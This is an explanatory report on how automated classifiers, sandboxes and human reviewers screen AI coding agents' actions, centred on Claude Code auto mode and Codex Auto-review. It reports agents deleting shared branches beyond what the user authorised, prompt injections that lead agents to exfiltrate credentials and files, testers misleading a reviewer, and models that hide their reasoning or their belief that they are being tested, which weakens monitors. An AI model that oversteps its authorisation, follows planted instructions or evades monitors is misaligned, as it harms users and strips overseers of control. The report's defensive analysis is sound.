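# Cognitive security for AI agents: how human and automated review are combined

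## What is being reviewed, and by whom

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using software tools to take actions such as running a shell command, editing a file, requesting a web page or sending a message. Agents act faster than people can read, so developers have begun to put an automated reviewer in front of the human one. The automated reviewer is a separate model or classifier that allows, blocks or flags the agent's actions. The human reviewer, who may be the agent's user or a specialist, now judges only some of those actions. Most of the direct evidence on how well this combination works comes from coding agents, and much of it comes from the companies that sell those agents.

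One such company is Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code and keeps an internal log of incidents. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from that log in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, and it can exist on the programmer's own machine, on a server the team shares, or on both. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and deleted them. The user may have meant only the local copies.

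Several things could have stopped the deletion. The command would have failed, regardless of anyone's judgment, if the agent had lacked network access or a credential that permits deletion on the server. An automated reviewer could have refused the command just before it ran. Anthropic says its reviewer would now do so, because the request was vague and the deletion was destructive and irreversible. The user could also have refused the command at an approval prompt, which halts the agent until a person allows or forbids one action. A moment earlier, the user could have pressed stop on noticing that the agent was listing the wrong set of branches. Once the command had run, only the colleagues were left to notice the deletion, when one of them eventually looked for a missing branch.

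Programmers delete branches all the time, so a reviewer can't spot the problem from the command alone. The reviewer has to judge whether the user's four words authorized the deletion.

### What "cognitive security" means

The term "cognitive security" is older than today's AI agents and comes from the study of propaganda. The information scientist Rand Waltzman coined it, according to the Information Professionals Association's *#1 Rand Waltzman on Cognitive Security*. In April 2017 Waltzman, then at the RAND Corporation, testified at a U.S. Senate hearing (*Cyber-Enabled Information Operations*, 2017). *Opening Statement of Rand Waltzman* (2017) proposed a study of what kind of organisation could manage cognitive security. The concern was that an adversary could change what people do by influencing what they believe. Policy writers still use the term this way. For example, Catena, Ditrych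 and Kovalčíková (2025), in *Smoke and mirrors*, apply it to Russian psychological operations against the European Union.

Cognitive security has no settled definition. *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (2025) compares several. A research lab at West Point defines it as maintaining rational decision-making under adversarial conditions. Other researchers mean nearly the reverse, the use of cognitive processes to improve computer security, which *An Introduction of System-Scientific Approaches to Cognitive Security* (2023) expressly rules out as a meaning. *Behavioral Outcomes of Human Cognitive Security within an Integrative Modeling Framework* (2026) cites a proposed definition covering any species and any domain, then narrows it to measurable human behaviour. *Defining Comprehensive Cognitive Security in the Digital Era* says the field "often lacks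 clear definitions" and proposes another.

Attackers can target code review by manipulating people, as propagandists do. In 2024 an attacker got a backdoor into XZ Utils, a compression suite on which most Linux machines depend. *Defending Minds, Not Just Machines*, by González, Fúster and colleagues, treats the episode as an attack on the judgement of one person, the unpaid volunteer who had maintained the project alone for years. A contributor under the name Jia Tan earned trust by doing the dull chores well, while unfamiliar accounts on the mailing lists complained about slow progress and pressed the maintainer to hand over more. The attacker then slipped the malicious code in through a part of the release process that reviewers rarely looked at. A developer elsewhere caught it after noticing that remote logins were using too much processor time. The paper's account involves no AI agents,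 but its definition of cognitive security includes overload as well as manipulation, and people who supervise agents are ordinarily overloaded.

Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), writing from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, argue in *Secure human oversight of AI* that attackers can target human oversight itself. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) adds that a person who must approve a software patch needs enough evidence to make the approval meaningful, and that a fluent summary can hide that evidence is missing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that even without an attacker, the way developers now build and deploy agents wears down the people who are supposed to oversee them.

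Here, cognitive security has the looser sense of protecting the judgements by which people and automated reviewers accept or refuse what an agent does. This doesn't require an adversary, because the branches are lost whether a tired user approves the deletion without proper checking or an attacker tricks the user into approving it.

### The layers

The first layer is a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and credentials an agent can reach, without judging what the agent does. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the sandbox in Claude Code lets the agent read files and write inside the project folder but denies network access by default, and it cut approval prompts by 84% because the agent can run largely undisturbed within those limits. In the branch case, it would have kept the agent from reaching the server. An attacker can still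 exploit whatever access the sandbox has to permit. Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, cannot work without contacting Anthropic's servers, so its sandbox allowed that traffic. An outside party showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could get the agent to upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account, even though the sandbox was working as designed.

For many users, the first reviewer is now automated. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August 2026. In this mode, classifiers take over approvals from the user. Enterprise and API customers still have to switch it on.

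An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why this layer is not enough on its own. A researcher sent an employee a prompt with a friendly request to run it. Among routine setup steps, the prompt instructed the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic's model-level defences look for departures from what the user wants, but here the user had entered the instruction. A sandbox that kept the credentials out of the agent's reach would have stopped it from sending them.

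The third layer is the human reviewer, and passing a case up to that person is called escalation. When Claude Code's classifier refuses an action, the agent receives the refusal with an instruction to find a safer path. Claude Code escalates to the user only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

The reviewer's expertise also matters. Anthropic regards approval prompts as workable in Claude Code because its typical user is a developer who can read a shell command. Many of the office workers who use Claude Cowork can't judge such a command, so Anthropic gave that product a fixed boundary instead of relying on the user's approval.

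The last is audit, the examination of records after the event. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises customers to log each human approval with its time and the reviewer's identity. The log establishes who approved what, but it may not reveal that anything went wrong. Anthropic warns that once hostile text in a tool's output has steered an agent into sending data out, the log shows a successful and authorised call.

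### The moments of review

Layers describe who or what does the checking. The timing of a check is separate from its layer and determines what a reviewer can still prevent.

| Moment | Automated reviewer | Human reviewer | What a reviewer can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an action | Allows or blocks it | Answers an approval prompt | The action itself |
| During a run | Halts the agent after repeated refusals | Interrupts the agent | The steps that remain |
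| On finished work | Scores the output | Reads it before accepting it | Use of the output, but not side effects along the way |
| After the fact | Scans logs | Audits logs and incidents | A repetition |

The point at which people review an agent's actions shifts as they gain experience. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many prompts, may partly explain the automatic approvals. The interruptions suggest that these users have also switched to letting the agent run and stepping in when it goes wrong, which works only if they notice the problem.

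Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer story and so a favourable one, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who keeps three or four sessions going and checks in when needed. When the agent reviews a colleague's code, the engineer goes back to approving each step and reads each review before it goes out. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* distinguishes five roles for the user (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer) and argues that the choice among them belongs to the designer, since even a very capable agent can stop and ask before every step.

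Finished work is hard to inspect because the cause of an error may lie much earlier in the run. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems from the first fault to the visible failure. In the larger of their two collections, the median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and most of the run then passed before it became visible. In 72% of the failed runs, something in the record had contradicted the error before the run ended. A person watching at the right moment might have noticed the contradiction, but a reviewer given only the final answer would have to reconstruct it or miss it. These figures deserve some caution because a language model annotated the runs, and Wang and colleagues report no check of its agreement with human annotators.

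### Miss rate, false-alarm rate and base rate

The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that a reviewer lets through. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that a reviewer stops or flags. Both apply to people as well as classifiers. Calculating how likely a flagged case is to be harmful requires both rates and the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are harmful.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%. A reviewer that catches 90% of harmful actions (a miss rate of 10%) and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would catch 9 of the 10 harmful actions and flag about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Whoever reads the alerts would receive about 109, of which 9, or about one in twelve, are real.

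With b for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f].

When the base rate b is this small, the false-alarm rate f matters far more than the miss rate m. A reviewer that missed nothing would still produce only 10 real alerts among 110. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave the same 9 real alerts among about 19, so a person reading them would have some reason to expect a real one. The base rate matters just as much. If one action in a hundred were harmful, the original reviewer would raise 189 alerts, and 90 of them would be real.

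Anthropic reports that the classifiers in auto mode have a miss rate of 17% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. They would stop about 48 of the 10,000 imaginary actions, including 8 harmful ones, and let 2 harmful ones pass. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could be considerably higher or lower. The calculation also still uses the invented base rate. A real one is hard to obtain because counting the harmful actions means finding those that every reviewer missed.

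### How common human checking is

Wang and colleagues cite findings that 68% of deployed agent systems run at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and that 74% rely primarily on human evaluation. Both figures come from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025, then narrowed the survey to 86 systems in production or pilot use.

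The original is more tentative than the citation. All questions were optional, so the 68% is based on answers about 60 systems, 47% of which ran fewer than five steps. The 74% comes from 31 respondents, who could tick several methods of evaluation, and 52% reported using a model as judge. These figures support the claim that human checking was common, but they give weaker support for "primarily", the word used in the paper's own abstract. "Evaluation" here also includes experts testing an agent during development, which differs from a person reading its live output. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents largely through their own networks and events, and they warn against treating the numbers as fixed estimates of prevalence.

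In the interviews, teams gave more detail about what people do. Six of the 20 teams kept their agents read-only. One of those agents diagnoses faults in running systems and proposes a plan, which engineers carry out. Three teams confined the agent to a sandbox or simulation. One of these agents rewrites code in a mirrored copy and merges it only after software checks pass. Every team that used a model as a judge paired it with human review. Code was unusual in having quick tests. A team with an AI agent for insurance learned of mistakes only through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

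These systems were also more constrained than many coding agents are now. Sixteen of the 20 teams had their agents follow a workflow people had set in advance. The last interview took place nine months before auto mode became a default. Engineers at Nuro now start research agents that keep working after everyone has finished for the day, according to Anthropic.

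## How automated reviewers screen an agent's actions

An agent that runs overnight can't wait for its user to approve each command, so something else has to decide which commands may run. In Claude Code, auto mode does this by sending the riskier actions to a classifier, a second language model with written instructions about what to block. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described their designs in detail and published error rates, nearly all from their own tests.

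### One action through auto mode

Take the branch deletion from Anthropic's incident log again, just before the agent runs the command.

Claude Code first checks the action against a list of tools that it always allows because they can't change anything, such as those for reading files or searching text. Users can add their own rules, such as one that lets the agent run a code formatter without asking. Auto mode keeps narrow rules like this but suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because otherwise the most damaging commands would never reach the classifier. Anthropic found that in June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules in effect approved everything.

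Claude Code then checks whether the action edits a file inside the project folder. It allows these edits without review because a person can inspect and undo them later using version control, which records every change to the code. The command to delete branches on a server isn't such an edit, so it goes to the classifier. The classifier also reviews most other shell commands, web requests, changes to files elsewhere on the machine and tasks that the agent delegates to other agents.

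The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model gives only a yes or no answer on whether Claude Code should block the action, and it is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass this fast filter and run immediately. When the filter flags an action, the model reads the same material again, with one instruction changed so that it reasons carefully before deciding. It checks the action against a list of block rules, then against a list of exceptions, and then considers whether the user authorized it.

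The block rules cover the branch deletion. One exception lets the agent push work to the branch it is using in the session, but not delete other branches. The user's request to "clean up old branches" doesn't clearly authorize the deletion either, so Claude Code would refuse the command and tell the agent why.

In March 2026 the default instructions contained more than twenty block rules. They covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security, acting on things the agent has no reason to trust, and skipping safeguards on shared systems. An organisation can add rules and list the servers and services it trusts. Until it does, the classifier trusts only the repository the agent is working in. The instructions also require the classifier to judge a command by what it would do, however harmless its wording. If the agent writes a script to a file and then runs it, the classifier judges the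 script's contents.

### What the classifier reads

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Claude Code removes the output of the agent's tools and anything the agent wrote about those commands.

The screening system removes the agent's explanations because they could persuade the classifier. An agent may justify a deletion by writing that the user implicitly approved it earlier, or that a branch is certainly its own. Such a statement can be wrong even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone, and a classifier that read it would be judging the agent's account of the action as well as the action.

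Prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions for the agent in a web page or file, usually arrives through tool output. The classifier never reads tool output, so the planted text can't steer it. Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs tool output anyway, because an action such as sending a file of passwords to an outside address conflicts with what the user asked for, whatever led the agent to try it. A separate probe scans tool output before the agent reads it and adds a warning if the content looks like an attempted hijack.

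The drawback is that the classifier can't trace where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool output made it worse at catching overeager actions, where the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorized. Showing it only the commands produced the lowest miss rate, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested. The user's messages are therefore included largely to prevent false alarms, but the classifier also tends to misread them.

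According to Anthropic's documentation, by November 2026 the classifier also read CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. Before a command that would discard unsaved changes to the code, it also received a report on what would be lost, which can't be determined from the command alone. Including CLAUDE.md is riskier, because Anthropic lists that file among the places where planted text could survive from one session to the next.

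When one agent delegates part of a task to another, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so anything in it looks as if the user authorized it. The classifier therefore checks the task when the first agent delegates it, while the user's actual messages are still available. It also reviews the second agent's work at the end. If it flags that work, the first agent still receives the results, with a warning attached.

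### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic published results for both stages in March 2026.

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless actions stopped | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

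The reasoning stage can release actions that the filter flagged but never sees those that the filter passed, so it can only lower the false-alarm rate and raise the miss rate. It releases about 95% of the harmless actions that the filter flags (8.1 of every 8.5) and about 11% of the overeager ones (10.4 of every 93.4).

In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, the full pipeline stopped about 48 actions, including 8 harmful ones. The fast filter alone would stop about 858, including 9 harmful ones. Adding the second stage therefore prevents about 810 needless refusals but lets through one more harmful action. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm that action would do.

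The 17% is the least certain figure in the table, since it amounts to 9 misses in 52 cases. If the cases are independent, a standard formula for a 95% confidence interval (Wilson's) is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The classifier missed 9 of 52 overeager actions, so the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. The filter's 6.6% would be 3.4 of the 52 actions, which isn't a whole number, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

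The interval also accounts only for chance variation in the sample. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it, so the set leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. If those are also harder for a classifier to recognise, the true miss rate is higher than the measured one. The synthetic set is much larger but covers only one kind of harm. The classifier did far better on it than on the real cases, which is some reason for caution about any miss rate measured on synthetic examples.

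### Misread consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the dangerous action, such as a deletion or a force push (a command that can overwrite a branch's shared history), but treated something in the conversation as permission for it. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes). Cleaning up a PR can involve a force push, but the user hadn't mentioned one. The classifier can also wrongly treat a user's approval of an earlier, similar action as covering the new one.

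This is hard to fix because the classifier has to accept some indirect evidence of consent. Otherwise, auto mode would block much of what users want, as the version that read only commands did. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The classifier has an easier task when the request sets a limit to compare the action with, which "Clean up the PR" does not. In an incident Anthropic reported in August, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing, and auto mode caught the mismatch when the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

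Anthropic's current documentation says that to lift a block, the user's message has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" doesn't lift a block unless the user also says which branch. An approval covers one action unless the user grants it as a standing permission, and some blocks stay in place whatever the user says. These rules make approval depend more on the user's wording. Anthropic's later tests mostly used synthetic attacks or, in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, planted commands, so they don't show whether the classifier now misreads real users less often.

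Users can also prohibit actions in the conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban in a later message, even if the agent decides it is time to push. The classifier finds the ban by rereading the conversation before each action, so the ban can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space and the message containing it disappears. A deny rule in the settings still applies after the conversation is condensed.

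### After a refusal

When an automated reviewer refuses an action, the agent can usually continue by looking for a safer one. A false alarm therefore adds one retry, whereas asking the user for approval would have paused the whole task until they returned. The refusal includes a reason, but in most sessions this is now only the name of the rule that matched.

After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode until the user approves the waiting action. Users can't change either limit.

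At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a classifier would mistakenly refuse about twenty of every 5,000 harmless actions. If these mistakes were independent, the chance of three in a row would be about one in 16 million (0.004³). In practice they aren't independent, because an agent may respond to a refusal by trying something similar. A run of three therefore suggests that the agent keeps attempting a kind of action the classifier blocks, but doesn't show whether the blocks are correct. Anthropic introduced the limit on refusals as a backstop against a compromised or overeager agent that keeps attempting blocked actions. Its documentation now says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems.

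Some runs have no user to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit. By November, it still blocked the action but let the agent keep working. A long job can now continue through a cluster of false alarms, but an agent that is trying to do something harmful also gets more attempts. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

The number of refusals is little evidence of whether they were correct. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included at least one refusal, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is effective. But if auto mode wrongly refused 0.4% of harmless actions, about 10% of sessions would include a refusal even if each session consisted of about 26 harmless actions.

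### Auto-review in Codex

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the reviewer OpenAI built for Codex. Codex acts freely inside a sandbox but must request approval to go beyond it, for example to use the network or edit a file in another folder. Auto-review sends these requests to a separate Codex agent. OpenAI keeps the two roles apart because it optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat approval as one more obstacle.

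Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Auto-review judged the other 720, approving 713 and refusing 7. After four of the refusals Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. The proportions depend on the kind of work and on how the user has configured the sandbox.

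Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI staff had approved by hand. The 0.9% it refused is roughly its false-alarm rate, assuming every human approval was correct. But people who approve from habit will have let some bad requests through, so a few of the refusals may have been right.

For harmful actions, Trębacz and colleagues relied on synthetic cases, since dangerous ones were too rare in OpenAI's own traffic:

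- Auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions.
- It refused 99.3% of prompt-injection cases that involved running hostile code, stealing secrets or uploading data. When OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the extra misses too minor to matter.
- On the hard version of a benchmark called MonitoringBench it scored 96.1%. A refusal at any point in a run counts as a success there, so some successes could come after the damage.

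The first result implies a miss rate of 9.7%, which isn't comparable to auto mode's 17% because OpenAI invented its cases and Anthropic took its cases from real sessions.

The reviewers also receive different information. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant commands with their output. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. Only the agent's reasoning is hidden from it. This reviewer could find out where a job number came from, which Anthropic's can't, but it is also exposed to the persuasive explanations and hostile text that Anthropic's design excludes. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, but don't say whether this exposure was the cause.

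Codex abandons its current turn (its work on one request from the user) after the reviewer refuses three times in a row, or ten times in the last fifty reviews. A user can overrule a refusal, but only for that exact action and for one retry. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of refusal.

Trębacz and colleagues write that nobody should treat Auto-review as a guarantee of security, and they don't expect systems of this kind ever to provide firm guarantees. They also don't present it as protection against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions. A scheming model could make its request look harmless, or it could do damage through actions inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't monitor.

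### How a sandbox reduces the number of decisions

Most of the reduction in OpenAI's snapshot came from the sandbox, which settled 93% of the actions without a reviewer. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains how the sandbox in Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Without a sandbox, almost any command might alter a system file or contact an unknown server, so Claude Code had to ask for permission to run nearly all of them. The sandbox prevents both, and its limits also apply to any program that a command starts. Network traffic passes through a proxy that connects only to approved sites. Claude Code then has to ask only when a command tries to cross a limit.

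Limits on an agent's network access and file access depend on each other. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out any credentials it managed to read. An agent that could change any file could tamper with the sandbox and regain network access.

A sandbox can also make the remaining alerts more trustworthy, because it removes harmless actions from review and so raises the base rate of harm among the rest. The earlier reviewer, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, raised 109 alerts over 10,000 actions, and only 9 were real. Suppose that a sandbox settles 9,280 of those actions, as in OpenAI's snapshot, and that all 10 harmful ones are among the remaining 720. The reviewer still catches 9 but wrongly flags only 7 of the 710 harmless actions, so more than half of its 16 alerts are real. This example favours the sandbox because it assumes that every harmful action reaches the reviewer.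 An agent can also do harm inside a sandbox, for example by overwriting a user's unsaved work, and a reviewer at the boundary will miss that.

OpenAI advises users who see too many routine requests to adjust the boundary first, rather than train the reviewer to approve them. The adjustments should be narrow, such as adding one folder or allowing one exact test command. Allowing every command that begins with "python" would undo the boundary, but Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had done so. One user had given standing approval to a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections off.

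Sandboxes need upkeep because someone has to configure each new capability, and much useful work requires network access. Claude Code now uses the classifier to reduce this upkeep. Each sandboxed command comes with a list of the sites it needs, and the classifier judges the command and the list together. If it approves, the sandbox opens those sites for that command only.

### From optional preview to default

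Auto mode began as an optional research preview for Team customers, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It became the default on individual and Team plans in August 2026. By November it was also the default for interactive sessions on Enterprise plans and through cloud providers, where customers initially had to turn it on.

Anthropic strengthened the classifier before the August change. The classifier should now never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier also checks whether a push is going to a public or private destination, since a push that is routine for a private destination can be a leak if the destination is public.

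Because edits inside the project folder go unreviewed, an agent could change a build script there so that it leaks a password the next time it runs. The current block list closes this gap by having the classifier look for such changes when the agent commits or pushes them. Other rules protect human review of finished work by stopping the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, approving its own pull request, or disabling a test that guards a security feature.

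In adversarial tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, auto mode's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after the hardening. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. In July, Trajectory Labs ran 720 prompt-injection attempts in a comparison that Anthropic commissioned. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, and 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

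The July comparison is better evidence about the agents than about their reviewers. With the protections off, attacks succeeded against the Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. Attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time without protections, and Auto-review and the Codex sandbox together prevented about two thirds of these. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

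Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what auto mode replaces. Anthropic said in March that auto mode is a large improvement for someone who had switched off all permission checks, but arguably a step back for someone who carefully reads every command. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with checks off. However, a default setting also applies to people who read every command, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

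On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. The safety data it published with the announcement cover only Claude Code. In other apps the agent takes different actions, often for users who aren't programmers, so the error rates may be different.

### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

Both reviewers judge what an agent does, so an agent could get past them with a series of commands that each look ordinary. Anthropic and OpenAI both suggest pairing them with a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning, which might reveal a bad intention behind those commands. A reviewer like auto mode can still stop a harmful command when the written reasoning hides the command's purpose.

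Monitors that read an agent's written reasoning may be getting less effective. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Because a monitor that reads text can't detect reasoning that a model doesn't write down, Lindsey sees a growing need for monitors that inspect activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text.

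One method translates those numbers into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If a description leaves out too much, the second model can't rebuild the activation, so training favours informative descriptions. Training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, and the researchers checked their findings with independent methods. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they used the technique to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

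Lindsey says Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools of this kind. Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

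## Choosing which cases go to a person

An automated reviewer can allow an action, block it or escalate it to a person. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as a step that suspends the agent until a higher authority answers, so escalating delays the agent and takes up the person's attention. Whether escalation is worthwhile depends on the action and on how well the person can judge it.

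### When asking is worth the cost

If an action has probability p of causing harm of size L, the expected harm from allowing it without review is pL.

Asking a person costs c, which covers both their time and the delay. The person stops a harmful action with probability q, so an expected loss of p(1 − q)L remains. The person may also refuse a harmless action, with probability f, and each wrong refusal costs B in lost work. The expected cost of escalating is therefore

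c + p(1 − q)L + (1 − p)fB.

Escalating is cheaper than allowing when this total is less than pL, which simplifies to

p × q × L > c + (1 − p) × f × B.

The left side is the loss the person can be expected to prevent, and the right side is the loss from asking. q is one minus the person's miss rate, and f is the person's false-alarm rate.

If a harm would cost 10,000, a review costs 1, and the reviewer never refuses a harmless action (f = 0), review is worthwhile when p > c/(qL). For a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions, p must exceed 1 in 9,000, or about 0.011%. The threshold rises to 1 in 1,360, or about 0.074%, for a reviewer who catches only 13.6%, a rate found among people approving an agent's actions one at a time.

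A developer should therefore send fewer cases to the weaker reviewer, because each request costs the same but prevents less than a sixth as much harm. Weaker review leaves more risk, which is a reason to tighten the sandbox, block more actions or find a better reviewer.

The two thresholds can lead to opposite decisions. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, auto mode's classifier let through about 9,950, of which 2 were harmful, a base rate of about 0.02% that lies between the thresholds. Having the stronger reviewer read all of these actions would cost about 9,950 and prevent about 18,000 in losses. Having the weaker reviewer read them would cost the same but prevent only about 2,700. This calculation is optimistic for both reviewers, because people tire and their catch rate may fall long before they reach the last action.

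Wrong refusals raise the threshold further. If the stronger reviewer refused one harmless action in 20 and each wrong refusal cost 20, the threshold would double to about 0.022%.

### When blocking is better than asking

The automated reviewer can also block the action without asking a person. This prevents the harm but causes a loss of B if the action was harmless, so the expected loss is (1 − p)B.

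With the same numbers, and with f = 0 and B = 20, blocking has a lower expected loss than asking the stronger reviewer once p exceeds about 1.9%, and a lower expected loss than asking the weaker one once p exceeds about 0.22%.

| Share of harmful actions the person catches | Allow if p is below | Escalate if p is between | Block if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.011% | 0.011% and 1.9% | 1.9% |
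| 13.6% | 0.074% | 0.074% and 0.22% | 0.22% |

Escalation makes sense only for cases in the middle band, and a weaker reviewer narrows that band from both ends. With these costs, no case is worth escalating to a reviewer who catches less than about 5% of harmful actions.

The band of cases worth sending to a person also disappears if a wrong refusal is less of a burden than a review. This is often nearly true in Claude Code's auto mode, where a wrong refusal usually leads only to a retry. That is a good reason for Claude Code to block an action first and ask a person later.

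The size of the possible loss matters as much as its probability, p. For a loss of 100 instead of 10,000, the stronger reviewer is worth asking only when p exceeds about 1.1%. A reviewer therefore needs to estimate both how suspicious an action looks and how much damage it could do.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simpler rule: escalate if the agent's chance of success falls below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if it would exceed a spending limit. This is easier to implement and audit because nobody has to quantify the harm. But any one condition triggers escalation, so an irreversible action goes to a person even when harm is extremely unlikely. The rule also doesn't account for whether the person is likely to catch a mistake.

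### Selective classification

In selective classification, a model decides the cases it is confident about and declines to decide the rest. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to 1970, when Chow weighed the penalty for a wrong answer against the penalty for declining to answer.

The model gives each case a confidence score, and the developer sets a threshold τ. Two quantities describe the result, here in the form that *GLiDE* (2026) uses:

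coverage(τ) = cases scoring at least τ / all cases

selective risk(τ) = wrong decisions among cases scoring at least τ / cases scoring at least τ

Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides alone, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. A higher threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is informative, also lowers selective risk. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. If the score is unrelated to the model's mistakes, the curve is roughly flat, because passing the "least confident" cases to a person removes right and wrong decisions in equal proportion. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) explains that the area under the curve summarises performance across all thresholds, and that a smaller area is better.

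A developer can move the threshold at any time without retraining the model. *GLiDE* distinguishes using a threshold from abstention, where a model learns in training to answer "I don't know".

To choose a threshold, the developer needs to know what review costs, but the basic method doesn't account for the human reviewer's accuracy. It may therefore pass a hard case to someone who would do even worse than the model.

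### Learning to defer

Learning to defer addresses this by comparing the model with the person on each case. Let h(x) be the model's answer to case x, m the person's answer and y the correct one. A second function, the rejector r(x), equals 1 if the system defers to the person and 0 if the model decides. The standard loss, as Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, state it, is

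E[(1 − r(x)) · 1(h(x) ≠ y) + r(x) · 1(m ≠ y)].

E is the average over cases, and 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The loss is the share of final answers that are wrong, whether the model or the person gave them. The best rejector defers when the person is at least as likely as the model to be right about that case.

Suppose a selective classifier sends a person every case in which the model is less than 80% sure. If the model is 60% likely to be right about a case and the person only 50%, the classifier would send the case to the person, but a system that has learned to defer would keep it. If the model is 90% likely to be right and the person 99%, the classifier would keep the case, while the system that has learned to defer would send it to the person.

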